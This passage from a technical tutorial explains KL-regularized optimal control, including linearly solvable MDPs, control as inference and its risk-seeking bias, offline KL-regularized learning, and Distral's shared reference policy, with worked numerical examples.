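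The first equation gives $z(2)=3z(1)$, and substituting this into the second gives $z=(1/11,\,3/11,\,1)$. In state 1 the two passive probabilities are equal, so the odds depend only on the desirabilities, 1/11 and 3/11, and the controller moves right with probability 3/4. In state 2 the desirabilities are 1/11 and 1, and it moves right with probability 11/12.

| Controller | Moves right from 1 | Moves right from 2 | Expected cost from 1 | Expected cost from 2 |
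|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive dynamics | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4.159 | 2.773 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 2.773 | 1.386 |
| Optimal | 3/4 | 11/12 | 2.398 | 1.299 |

The controller pushes harder in state 2 because a wrong move there raises the remaining cost more. Moving left from state 2 leaves a remaining cost of $\ln 11\approx2.398$, while moving right leaves none. In state 1, staying leaves a remaining cost only $\ln 3\approx1.099$ higher than moving to state 2 does.

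The equations can also be solved iteratively by starting with every $z$ equal to 1 and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. For state 1, this gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.156 and 0.117, approaching 0.091. Each round eventually multiplies the error by about 0.40. Todorov proves that the iteration always converges for first-exit problems, and that higher state costs can speed it up.

The optimal transitions also determine the state costs. In a single decision, the policy determines the rewards only up to an unknown constant. In the chain, the odds of 3 to 1 in state 1 and 11 to 1 in state 2 imply that $z$ is proportional to $(1,3,11)$, and putting these numbers into the linear equation gives a cost of $\ln 2$ for both states. The constant can be recovered here because the states are linked, so a higher cost per step would make the controller hurry more. For noisy data, Todorov finds the best-fitting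 $v$ by convex optimization.

If the state cost of each step is a large number $\rho$ instead of $\ln 2$, the state costs dominate and $v(s)/\rho$ approaches the length of the shortest path to the goal. With $\rho=40$ in the chain, $v(1)/\rho$ is about 2.03, which rounds down to the correct length of 2. Todorov used this method on a map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 connections. Rounding down gave every shortest path length correctly, and the method was about five times faster than dynamic programming adapted to the task. However, $\rho$ cannot be arbitrarily large, because a node 15 steps from the destination has a desirability below $e^{-15\rho}$, which a computer rounds to zero if $\rho$ is large enough.

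### Systems that never stop

When a system has no goal and runs forever, the total cost is usually infinite, so the designer minimizes the average cost per step, $c$. The function $v$ now measures how much more it costs to start in one state than in another, and $v(s)+c$ replaces $v(s)$ on the left of the Bellman equation. The same steps as before lead to

$$e^{-c}z(s)=e^{-q(s)}\sum_{s'}\pi_0(s'|s)\,z(s').$$

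This is an eigenvector problem for the matrix with entries $e^{-q(s)}\pi_0(s'|s)$. The eigenvalue is $e^{-c}$, so the largest eigenvalue gives the smallest average cost. Desirabilities must be positive, and if every state can reach every other under $\pi_0$, only the largest eigenvalue has an eigenvector whose entries are all positive.

Suppose a machine is either jammed, which costs $\ln 2$ per step, or running, which costs nothing. Under the passive dynamics, it is equally likely to be jammed or running at the next step. The matrix has rows $(1/4,1/4)$ and $(1/2,1/2)$, its largest eigenvalue is 3/4, and the corresponding eigenvector is $(1,2)$. The optimal controller therefore makes the probability of running at the next step 2/3. The average cost is $\ln(4/3)\approx0.288$, compared with 0.347 under the passive dynamics.

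Discounted problems do not become linear, because with a discount factor $\gamma$ the right-hand side contains $z(s')^\gamma$ in place of $z(s')$. Todorov observed that iteration still converges quickly. Treating the discount as a chance that the run ends at each step, as Levine does, restores linearity only if the controller may also change this chance, subject to the usual KL penalty, which is a different problem.

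### One divergence over whole trajectories

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, reach the same solution without starting from the Bellman equation. They fix a number of steps $T$ and write the entire cost of a controller as one divergence. Let $Q(\tau)$ be the sum of the state costs along a trajectory $\tau$. Since the per-step divergences add up to a trajectory divergence,

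$$C(\pi)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,\pi_0(\tau)\big)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q(\tau)]=\sum_\tau\pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{-Q(\tau)}}.$$

This has the form of a single decision among whole trajectories. With $Z=\sum_\tau\pi_0(\tau)e^{-Q(\tau)}$, the optimum is $\pi^*(\tau)=\pi_0(\tau)e^{-Q(\tau)}/Z$ and the lowest cost is $-\log Z$. Unusually for control theory, the optimal cost can be computed from an average over the behavior of the uncontrolled system.

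In the chain, where a run lasts until it reaches the goal, a run of $N$ steps has passive probability $2^{-N}$, and its factor $e^{-Q}$ is also $2^{-N}$. The direct run from state 1 takes two steps, so its weight is 1/16. There is one run of three steps, with weight 1/64, and there are two runs of four steps, with weight 1/256 each. The weights of all possible runs add up to 1/11, so the lowest cost is $\ln 11$, as before. Under the optimal controller, the direct run has probability $\tfrac{1/16}{1/11} = \tfrac{11}{16}$, which equals $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{11}{12}$.

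Nobody has to list the trajectories one by one. A backward pass starts at the last step with the message $m_T(s)=e^{-q(s)}$ and computes

$$m_t(s)=e^{-q(s)}\sum_{s'}\pi_0(s'|s)\,m_{t+1}(s').$$

Statisticians also use the recursion for desirability to infer a system's hidden states from a series of measurements. The passive dynamics corresponds to the prior, and $e^{-q(s)}$ to the likelihood of a measurement. Each message in the recursion is the desirability of a state at time $t$.

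The link to inference is most useful when a state has many parts, such as the joints of an arm or the positions of several robots. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of parts. But if the parts move independently under the passive dynamics, and each cost term involves only a few of them, the problem is a sparse graphical model, a network that records which variables depend directly on each other. Exact and approximate inference methods can then compute the optimal control.

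### Stacking blocks

Kappen and colleagues tested this on blocks stacked at locations around a ring. Under the passive dynamics, the top block at a random location moves left, moves right or stays in place at each step. The first task was to turn one given arrangement into another in a given number of steps, with no state cost along the way.

With four blocks, four locations and eight steps, the junction tree method could solve the problem exactly. The task was to move a tower from location 1 to location 3, on the opposite side of the ring. The optimal controller gave the first block equal probabilities of going left and right. Taking the most probable move at each step spread the blocks over all four locations and then rebuilt the tower at location 3.

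With four blocks, six locations and eleven steps, the junction tree needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. Kappen and colleagues therefore tried two approximations on 50 random instances of each size. Belief propagation, which passes messages between neighboring variables as if the network had no loops, converged quickly with four locations and found a correct plan every time. With more locations it failed to converge, largely regardless of the number of blocks. The cluster variation method, which replaces the full distribution with overlapping distributions over small groups of variables, found a correct plan in every instance but took more computing time.

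A second task penalized spreading the blocks out instead of specifying a target arrangement, so the controller also had to work out where to build the tower. On this task belief propagation gave no reliable result. The cluster variation method handled 40 blocks on 8 locations over 80 steps with about 27 megabytes of memory, but it needed about an hour of computation per step. Kappen and colleagues describe the solution only as apparently accurate, because they had no exact result to compare it with.

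The memory figure makes the control problem look harder to solve exactly than it is. Blocks never appear or vanish, so four blocks on six locations have only 126 arrangements, and a direct backward pass over them would be trivial. The 40 blocks have about 63 million arrangements with at most 17 successors each, which makes the computation large but feasible. The junction tree needs 15 gigabytes because of how it represents the problem.

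The same paper includes a harder case, a cooperative game in which ten hunters on a grid of 400 squares have about $10^{26}$ joint positions. Each hunter can catch a hare alone, but a stag, which is worth more, requires two. The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ works like $\beta$. At $\lambda=10$, belief propagation sent every hunter after a hare. At $\lambda=0.1$, the hunters cooperated to catch stags, except those too far away to reach one in time. Cooperation requires a larger departure from a random walk, so it is worthwhile only when the penalty is low. The method also needed more iterations as $\lambda$ fell, and at very small values it sometimes failed to converge.

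### Continuous motion and path integrals

For a vehicle or an arm, position and time are continuous and the controller applies a force. In one dimension, let the state drift at rate $a(x)$, let the controller add a push $u$, and let Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ act on the state. After a short time $h$, the passive state is approximately Gaussian with mean $x+ha(x)$ and variance $h\sigma^2$. The push shifts the mean by $hu$ and leaves the variance alone. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance:

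$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{(hu)^2}{2h\sigma^2}=\frac{h\,u^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Adding this up over time gives a quadratic control cost, which engineers had long used as a measure of energy. The normalizer becomes a path integral, which is an average of $e^{-Q}$ over the random paths of the uncontrolled system. Kappen developed path-integral control for such systems in 2005, and he and his colleagues later derived it as the continuous Gaussian limit of KL control. The best push is $u^*=\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dx}\log z(x)$, so the controller pushes toward higher desirability.

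The discrete controller can reshape the whole distribution, whereas a force can only shift the Gaussian. Dvijotham and Todorov (*Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, 2012) explain that this extra freedom does not change the optimal control as the time step shrinks to zero. They also trace the exponential transformation back to earlier work in physics and control. They say it remained a mathematical curiosity in control for over 30 years, and nobody used it to solve control problems.

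A designer can use the path integral to estimate desirability by running the system without control and averaging $e^{-Q}$ over the runs. If runs with low $Q$ are rare, a few of them dominate the average. Sampling with a better controller helps, but correcting for the change in sampling requires a model of the passive dynamics.

Todorov's Z-learning updates the estimate after every passive transition from $s$ to $s'$:

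$$\hat z(s)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,\hat z(s)+\eta\,e^{-q(s)}\,\hat z(s'),$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. Because the equation is linear in $z$, a single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of its right-hand side for the current $\hat z$. This would not be true of the equation for $v$, which takes the logarithm of an average. Todorov compared Z-learning with Q-learning, a standard method that stores a value for each pair of state and action. The two converged equally fast on a small grid world, and Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one. However, he built the test problems to satisfy the assumptions of Z-learning, while Q-learning makes no use of that structure.

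### Combining solutions for different goals

Linear equations have a property that the ordinary Bellman equation lacks: a weighted sum of solutions is again a solution. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, applies this to problems that share the same dynamics and state costs and differ only in the final cost $f_k$ of ending in each terminal state. If a new final cost satisfies

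$$e^{-f(s)}=\sum_k w_k\,e^{-f_k(s)}$$

at every terminal state, then $z(s)=\sum_kw_kz_k(s)$ everywhere. The old solutions give the new one without any further optimization.

A version of the chain with an exit at each end shows how the policies combine. Under the passive dynamics, the system moves from state 1 to the left exit or state 2, and from state 2 to state 1 or the right exit, with probability 1/2 each. Each step has a cost of $\ln 2$. A closed exit has infinite final cost and therefore zero desirability.

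| Open exits | z(1) | z(2) | Probability of moving right from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right only | 1/15 | 4/15 | 1 |
| Left only | 4/15 | 1/15 | 1/16 |
| Both | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The desirabilities in the last row are the sums of those above. The combined policy is a weighted average of the individual policies, with weights $w_kz_k(s)/z(s)$ that depend on the current state. In state 1, the policy for the right exit has weight 1/5 and the policy for the left exit has weight 4/5, so the combined probability of moving right is $\tfrac15\cdot1+\tfrac45\cdot\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac14$. A plain average of the two policies would move right, away from the nearer exit, with probability 17/32.

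The cost from state 1 is also lower with both exits open. It is $\ln 3\approx1.10$, compared with 1.32 when only the nearer exit is open, because the system can still finish at low cost if it drifts the wrong way. In general, a state has a lower cost when several routes lead from it to a good outcome.

The combined final cost is low wherever at least one of the component costs is low, so the rule produces controllers for reaching at least one of several goals. It does not produce a controller that must keep two final costs low at once, because that would require multiplying the factors $e^{-f_k}$ at the terminal states, and a product of solutions to the linear equation is generally not a solution.

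Todorov applied the rule to a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow, moving in a horizontal plane. The model had about 20 million states, but each had only about 50 successors, and the solver took less than two minutes. The controller that combined two targets moved the hand to one or the other depending on where the hand started. It could also switch targets if something pushed the hand off course.

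### What the assumptions exclude

The method requires that the controller can freely choose next-state probabilities. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost* (Guan, Raginsky and Willett, 2014) contrasts this with an ordinary problem, in which a finite set of actions gives only finitely many next-state distributions. If no action in the chain moves right with probability above 0.8, the controller cannot move right from state 2 with probability 11/12.

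The assumption is harmless when every action leads to one known next state, because choosing action probabilities is then the same as choosing next-state probabilities. This is true of a language model writing a single answer. Actions with random outcomes need a different equation.

For problems outside his class, Todorov constructs an approximation within it. He chooses passive dynamics and state costs so that each original action, treated as a next-state distribution, has its original cost. He then solves this problem and replaces the optimal distribution in each state with the nearest original action. In a test on a machine-repair problem with 100 levels of wear, ten levels of repair spending and 50 time steps, the resulting policy performed 0.9% worse than the optimum, while a random policy performed 64% worse. Todorov had no theoretical bound on the error. Li and Schrater, in *Efficient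 Learning in Linearly Solvable MDP Models*, also construct passive dynamics from general transition matrices, to use the framework for learning.

Noise and control must also act in the same directions. Suppose a boat's engine pushes it only forward and backward while waves push it sideways. The passive dynamics then includes random sideways motion, and the formula for the optimal transition would reduce that motion even though the engine cannot. The formulation also fails if the engine can push in a direction in which the boat never drifts by chance, because pushing that way makes the KL divergence infinite. Todorov considers this requirement a more significant limitation than the KL form of the control cost, because it rules out disturbances that the controller cannot oppose.

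The control cost also depends on the noise. In the formula $u^2/(2\sigma^2)$, halving $\sigma$ quadruples the cost of the same push, although a less noisy motor does not need more fuel. Todorov suggests raising the state costs to compensate, which has the same effect on the policy as lowering $\beta$. This corrects the overall level of the control cost but not the relative costs of different motors. A motor with a tenth of another's noise variance must still have ten times the control cost for the same push, so the framework cannot represent a system in which the more precise motor also has the lower control cost.

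The original problem minimizes expected cost and ignores how much the cost varies between runs. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) adds a parameter $\alpha$ for the attitude to risk, which is positive for controllers that avoid variable costs and negative for controllers that seek them. The equation stays linear, with $z=e^{-(1-\alpha)v}$ for $\alpha\neq1$, but only because the paper also replaces the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL as a special case. A more cautious controller accepts a higher control cost to avoid long runs. In the three-state chain, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 increases the probability of moving right from 0.75 to 0.77 in state 1 and from 0.917 to 0.946 in state 2.

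The same mathematics describes a game against an adversary who disturbs the system. Dvijotham and Todorov say in *Linearly Solvable Markov Games* that this version can apply to any noisy dynamical system. In an example from their survey of the field, a vehicle can settle on a high, steep hill or a lower, gentler one. The controller divides its time about equally between them when $\alpha=0$ and favors the steep hill when $\alpha$ is negative. When $\alpha$ is positive, it favors the gentle hill, because a small disturbance can push the vehicle off the steep one.

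Guan and colleagues drop the assumption that the state costs are known in advance. The costs can change arbitrarily, and the controller learns each one only after choosing its move. Their method divides time into phases of increasing length and, in each phase, uses the optimal policy for the average of the costs from earlier phases. Computing this policy requires only finding an eigenvector. If the state costs are bounded and the passive dynamics keeps visiting all parts of the state space, the average loss per step relative to the best fixed policy shrinks toward zero. The controller still sets the next-state probabilities directly.

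## Choosing actions when outcomes are random

A robot usually cannot choose its next state. It picks an action $a$, such as a motor command, and the environment draws the next state at random from a fixed rule $P(s'|s,a)$. In this setting, the KL penalty applies only to the action probabilities, and the controller cannot change $P$.

### The soft Bellman equations

Let $V(s)$ be the soft value of a state, the largest attainable expected total of future reward minus penalty. If the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards, the expected total before the penalty for this choice is

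$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

Choosing the action is then a single decision with $Q$ in place of the reward, so the formula for a single decision gives the best value and the best policy:

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(a|s)=\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

These are the soft Bellman equations. In a task with a fixed number of steps, the controller solves them backward from the last step. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $V$ approaches the maximum of $Q$ over the actions the reference policy can take, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. As $\beta$ grows, $V$ approaches the average of $Q$ under the reference policy.

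The equations are generally nonlinear, even in terms of the desirability $z(s)=e^{V(s)/\beta}$ that made Todorov's equation linear. Substituting it gives

$$z(s)=\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}\prod_{s'}z(s')^{P(s'|s,a)}.$$

The product is a weighted geometric mean of the desirabilities of the possible next states. If every action leads to one known state, the product has a single factor and the equation becomes linear. *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) shows this for a uniform reference.

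### A safe action and a risky one

In linearly solvable control, tilting whole trajectories gave the optimal controller. The same recipe here would be

$$p^*(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

often called the trajectory posterior because it has the form of Bayes' rule. But $\pi_0(\tau)$ contains the transition probabilities as well as the action probabilities, so the tilt makes good luck more likely along with good actions.

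Suppose a safe action pays 1, and a risky action pays 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The reference takes each with probability 1/2, and $\beta=1$. There are three possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Reference probability | Reward | Weight | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.147 |
| Risky, pays off | 0.05 | 5 | 7.421 | 0.804 |
| Risky, fails | 0.45 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.049 |

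The soft Bellman equations use the expected rewards, which give $Q=0.5$ for the risky action and $Q=1$ for the other. The odds of the risky action are therefore $e^{-0.5}$ to 1, and the optimal policy chooses it with probability 0.378. In the trajectory posterior that probability is 0.853, because the posterior raises the risky action's chance of paying off from 10% to 94%.

A controller that adopted the posterior's action probabilities would still face the real 10% chance. Its expected reward minus penalty would be 0.298, lower than the reference policy's 0.75 and the optimal policy's 0.781.

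Lowering the penalty widens the gap:

| β | Optimal policy takes the risk | Posterior takes the risk | Chance of a payoff in the posterior, given the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.488 | 0.491 | 0.155 |
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.997 | 0.9996 |

The recursion for the posterior values the future at $\beta\log\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)e^{V(s')/\beta}$ instead of the average of $V(s')$. When $\beta$ is large, this is about the average plus the variance divided by $2\beta$, so the recursion adds a bonus for variability. In terms of desirability, it uses an arithmetic mean instead of a geometric mean. This makes the equation linear again, but an arithmetic mean is never below the geometric one, so the recursion never undervalues a gamble and usually overvalues it.

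### Control as inference

Control as inference treats the choice of actions as a question about probabilities. Levine introduces a yes-or-no variable at each step, called optimality, which is "yes" with probability $e^{r/\beta}$. This is a valid probability only if rewards do not exceed zero, so the designer first subtracts the highest reward from every reward, which does not change the posterior. In the example, the safe action is then optimal with probability $e^{-4}\approx0.018$ and the risky one with probability 0.106. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a run marked optimal began with the risky action is again 0.853.

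*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the resulting optimism an artifact of exact inference. The inference is correct, but it is about successful runs, and the mistake is to use it as a policy for future ones. For example, most people who became rich overnight may have bought a lottery ticket, but that is a poor reason to buy one. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the same bias in planners that condition on reaching a goal.

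Levine corrects it with variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the closest member of a restricted family. Every distribution in his family has the true starting and transition probabilities, and only the policy can vary. The transition terms then cancel as they did between two policies, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,p^*(\tau)\big)=\log Z-\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}.$$

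The closest member of the family is therefore the policy with the highest KL-regularized objective. In the example, $\log Z$ is 2.222 and the best objective is 0.781, so a divergence of 1.441 nats remains. No policy can remove this divergence, because that would require changing the odds of the gamble. A policy that copies the posterior's action probabilities has a larger divergence, 1.924 nats, because it gambles often and usually loses.

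Minimizing the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\pi)$, over the same family does give the posterior's action probabilities. A learner minimizes this forward KL when it samples runs from the reference, weights them by exponentiated reward and fits a policy to imitate them. It therefore learns to take the risk with probability 0.853, even with unlimited data.

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids the bias differently, by inferring a whole deterministic policy. For one decision with random rewards, this method agrees with entropy regularization. The two can differ when a run returns to a state, because a deterministic policy repeats its earlier choice, while an entropy-regularized policy samples again.

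### How the uncorrected version seeks risk

Levine explains the bias as an assumption that the controller can influence the transitions but incurs a penalty for doing so. In the example, raising the chance of a payoff from 0.1 to 0.943 raises the expected reward of the risky action to 4.714 and incurs a penalty of 1.958 nats. Subtracting the penalty gives the action a value of 2.756, although its true expected reward is 0.5.

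*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by optimizing the policy and an artificial transition rule together, with a KL penalty on each. If the transition penalty has weight $\lambda$, the future value is $\lambda\log\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)e^{V(s')/\lambda}$. Setting $\lambda=\beta$ gives the trajectory posterior. As $\lambda\to\infty$, the artificial transition rule approaches $P$, which recovers the soft Bellman equations.

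Ito and Kashima arrive at a similar family by changing the divergence. They keep the true transitions but minimize a Rényi divergence of order $1+\eta$ between the policy's trajectories and the posterior. With a uniform reference, $\beta=1$ and total cost $C(\tau)$, they prove that this is equivalent to minimizing

$$\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\exp\Big(\eta\Big[C(\tau)+\sum_t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big]\Big).$$

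For small $\eta$, this is approximately the mean of the bracket plus $\eta/2$ times its variance, so a positive $\eta$ makes the controller avoid risk and a negative $\eta$ makes it seek risk. The limit $\eta\to0$ is the KL-regularized problem, and as $\eta$ approaches $-1$ the optimal policy approaches the posterior's. In the example, the probability of taking the risk is 0.853 in the limit $\eta\to-1$, 0.623 at $\eta=-0.5$, 0.378 in the limit $\eta\to0$ and 0.290 at $\eta=1$. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) extends the correspondence to continuous time.

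The bias also appears without a jackpot. Suppose a cart at position $x$ receives a push $u$ and Gaussian noise with variance 1, so its next position is $x+u$ plus the noise. The total cost is $u^2/2$ for the push plus half the square of the next position. With an entropy bonus and $\beta=1$, Ito and Kashima's formula for linear systems gives an average push of $-x/2$ for the optimal policy and $-x/3$ for the posterior. The posterior's push is too weak because the posterior treats noise that moves the cart back toward zero as more likely than it is.

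In *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012) study a learner that repeats the calculation, using each new policy as the next reference. If the learner holds the transitions fixed, the expected cost never rises and converges to the lowest cost attainable without a penalty. In the example, each round multiplies the odds of the risky action by $e^{-0.5}$, so after ten rounds its probability is below 0.01.

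Repeating the posterior calculation at $\beta=1$ multiplies the odds of gambling by 5.8 each time, so the learner ends up always gambling. Rawlik and colleagues prove that this iteration converges to the optimum of a risk-sensitive objective, which approaches ordinary expected cost when each update is small. At $\beta=10$, for example, each round multiplies the odds by 0.964, so the learner slowly settles on the safe action. The final choice switches from gambling to the safe action at $\beta\approx3.3$. Ordinary Bayesian inference can find a good policy, but only through many small updates.

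### When the two answers agree

The optimal policy and the posterior's policy agree for every reward function if transitions are deterministic, because each action then has only one outcome and there are no outcome probabilities to reweight. They also agree if the controller chooses the transitions, as in linearly solvable control, because the controller can then reweight the transitions as the posterior does. *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (2026) makes the same distinction between choosing a trajectory distribution freely and choosing among policies with fixed transitions.

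Partial control over the transitions is not enough. Rawlik and colleagues point out that, in discrete time, a controller that adds a push to Gaussian noise cannot generally produce the tilted distribution. In the cart example, the tilt would also reduce the variance of the noise, which a push cannot do. The answers can still coincide for particular rewards, for instance if all possible next states after an action have the same soft value.

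A random starting state causes no problem because the policy observes where it starts, but a random reward matters even for a single decision, because it has the same effect as a random transition into a good or bad final state.

Text generation without tools has deterministic transitions, so if the reward is a fixed function of the prompt and answer, tilting whole answers gives the same policy as solving the soft Bellman equations token by token. Bayesian accounts of language-model fine-tuning rely on this equivalence.

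*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that transitions stay deterministic when a model uses a tool, as long as the tool adds no randomness. A calculator, for example, always returns the same answer to the same sum, even if the model could not have predicted it. But a search engine may return different results for the same query, and a user may reply to the same message in many ways. A file's contents are also random to the model if they vary between tasks and the prompt does not determine them.

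For agents that use tools, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) defines the optimal values and policies recursively and treats the tool's outputs as external observations. The controller averages the soft value over these outputs and reweights only the model's own choices.

Calling the trajectory posterior risk-seeking can be misleading when an agent's reward is pass or fail. Suppose one tool leads to success with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, the reference uses them equally, and $\beta=0.1$. The optimal policy chooses the better tool $e^4\approx55$ times as often as the other, while the trajectory posterior chooses it only about 1.8 times as often, which is the ratio of the success probabilities. With only two possible rewards, the posterior cannot favor a rare large reward over a more reliable success. It still gives too much probability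 to the less reliable tool, because it puts little weight on the runs in which that tool fails.

### Learning from the reference's own data

So far the transition probabilities were known. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, asks how much data a learner needs when it must estimate them from a fixed dataset, often collected with the reference policy. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and $H$ is the effective horizon, which equals the largest possible discounted total reward.

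With deterministic transitions and exactly $H$ steps, the optimal policy gives each trajectory at most $e^{H/\beta}$ times its reference probability. So if $\beta$ is not too small, trajectories that are likely under the optimal policy are also reasonably likely under the reference. This bound can fail when transitions are random. The optimal policy may favor an action for its chance of a large payoff, miss the payoff, and favor a similar action in the next state. Each failed attempt raises the ratio of the trajectory's probability under the optimal policy to its reference probability, and the ratio can grow without limit over many failures in a row.

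Liu proves a weaker guarantee that always holds. For any event $E$ along a run,

$$\Pr_{\pi_0}(E)\ge e^{-2.75H/\beta}\,\Pr_{\pi^*}(E)^{\,1+6H/\beta}.$$

When $\beta=12H$, an event with probability 0.01 under the optimal policy has probability at least 0.0008 under the reference. At $\beta=H$ the exponent is 7 and the guaranteed probability is below $10^{-15}$, which is too small to be useful in practice. Liu shows that some power of this kind is unavoidable for $\beta\ge H$, although the constant 6 may be too large.

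The paper also bounds the number of samples needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimal objective. Let $K$ be the number of state-action pairs, and suppose that none is more than $C$ times as frequent under the optimal policy as in the data. For small $\epsilon$, every method needs on the order of

$$\frac{KCH^3}{\epsilon\max\{\epsilon,\beta\}}$$

samples on some problems. When $\epsilon$ is below $\beta$, halving the error requires about twice as much data, whereas without regularization it requires four times as much. Pessimistic soft value iteration, which lowers its estimates of $Q$ where samples are few, matches this rate up to logarithmic factors when $\beta\ge1.4H$ and the dataset's choice of state-action pairs does not depend on the unknown environment. With data from the reference, the same range of $\beta$ allows learning without any assumption about $C$, but the required sample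 size can grow by an extra power of $1/\epsilon$.

Without pessimism, a learner can overrate actions that succeeded by chance, even if it solves the correct equations. In Liu's example, the reference policy takes a main action half the time, and this action leads to a good state with probability 3/4. The rest of the time it takes one of many rare actions, each of which succeeds with probability 1/2. The data contain about one sample of each rare action, so many of them have an estimated success probability of 1. When $\beta$ is small enough, a learner that trusts these estimates puts at least half its probability on rare actions that happened to succeed. As the dataset grows, its expected loss stays a constant fraction of $H$, provided the number of rare actions grows too, while the pessimistic method's loss shrinks toward zero.

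However, in Liu's simulations, which used a different family of problems, the learner without pessimism lost less than both pessimistic versions. The constants in the theorems are so large that, at the simulated sample sizes, the guaranteed bounds on the loss are higher than the loss from simply keeping the reference. A coefficient of at least $1.4H$ also keeps the optimal policy's action probabilities within a factor of about 2 of the reference's at every state. This penalty is far heavier than in the language-model training described earlier, where the coefficient was 0.001.

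## Distral: learning a shared reference policy across tasks

So far the reference policy has been something known in advance, such as a system's passive dynamics or an existing language model. A robot learning several related tasks could instead learn its reference policy from the tasks themselves. For example, if every task begins with leaving a room through the same door, a reference policy that heads for the door makes all of them easier to learn.

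Teh and colleagues' Distral, short for "distill and transfer learning", gives each task its own policy and uses one shared policy, the distilled policy, as the reference for all of them. The more common approach of training a single network on all tasks at once often makes learning slower or less stable, because the tasks' gradients interfere with each other or one task's rewards dominate.

### The objective

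The $n$ tasks have the same states and actions, but their rewards and transition rules can differ. Write $\beta$ for the penalty coefficient, as before, and $\kappa$ for the weight of an extra entropy bonus. Distral maximizes

$$J(\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r_i(s_t,a_t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_i(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t|s_t)}-\kappa\log\pi_i(a_t|s_t)\Big)\Big]$$

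over the task policies and the reference $\pi_0$ together. In Distral's own symbols, $\beta=\alpha/\beta_{\mathrm{Distral}}$ and $\kappa=(1-\alpha)/\beta_{\mathrm{Distral}}$. A published setting of $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{Distral}}=5$, for example, means $\beta=\kappa=0.1$. The fraction $\alpha=\beta/(\beta+\kappa)$ is the KL penalty's share of the total regularization.

### Alternating between the tasks and the reference

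The simplest way to maximize this objective is to alternate. With $\pi_0$ fixed, the problem splits into one problem per task, and the soft Bellman equations solve each of them:

$$\pi_i(a|s)\propto\pi_0(a|s)^{\alpha}\,e^{Q_i(s,a)/(\beta+\kappa)}.$$

Without the entropy bonus, $\alpha=1$ and each task policy is the shared policy tilted toward that task's reward. Adding the bonus makes $\alpha<1$, and raising the shared policy to this power flattens it, which weakens its influence.

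With the task policies fixed, only the terms containing $\log\pi_0$ matter. Let $d_i(s)$ be the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$ in task $i$. The part of the objective that depends on the reference in that state is

$$\beta\sum_i d_i(s)\sum_a\pi_i(a|s)\log\pi_0(a|s).$$

This is a log-likelihood, so maximizing it means fitting $\pi_0$ to the actions that the task policies take. The best fit is their mixture, weighted by visits:

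$$\pi_0(a|s)=\frac{\sum_i d_i(s)\,\pi_i(a|s)}{\sum_i d_i(s)}.$$

Any reference policy other than the mixture lowers the objective by $\beta\sum_i d_i(s)$ times the KL divergence of the mixture from that policy. Tirumala and colleagues describe the mixture as the behavior that results from picking a task at random and running its policy.

Suppose two tasks last one step and start in the same state, where the robot can go forward or turn. Task 1 gives a reward of 2 for going forward, task 2 gives a reward of 1 for turning, and the other action in each task gives no reward. Let $\beta=1$ and $\kappa=0$, and start from a reference that chooses each action half the time.

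| Stage | Reference goes forward | Task 1 goes forward | Task 2 goes forward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt each task policy | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 2.054 |
| Refit the reference | 0.575 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 2.076 |
| Tilt again | 0.575 | 0.909 | 0.332 | 2.090 |
| Limit of many rounds | 0.713 | 0.948 | 0.477 | 2.116 |

In the first round, the odds of going forward are $e^2$ to 1 in task 1 and $e^{-1}$ to 1 in task 2, which give probabilities of 0.881 and 0.269. Both tasks visit the state equally often, so the refitted reference is the plain average, $(0.881+0.269)/2=0.575$. If task 2 visited it three times as often as task 1, the weighted average would be 0.422.

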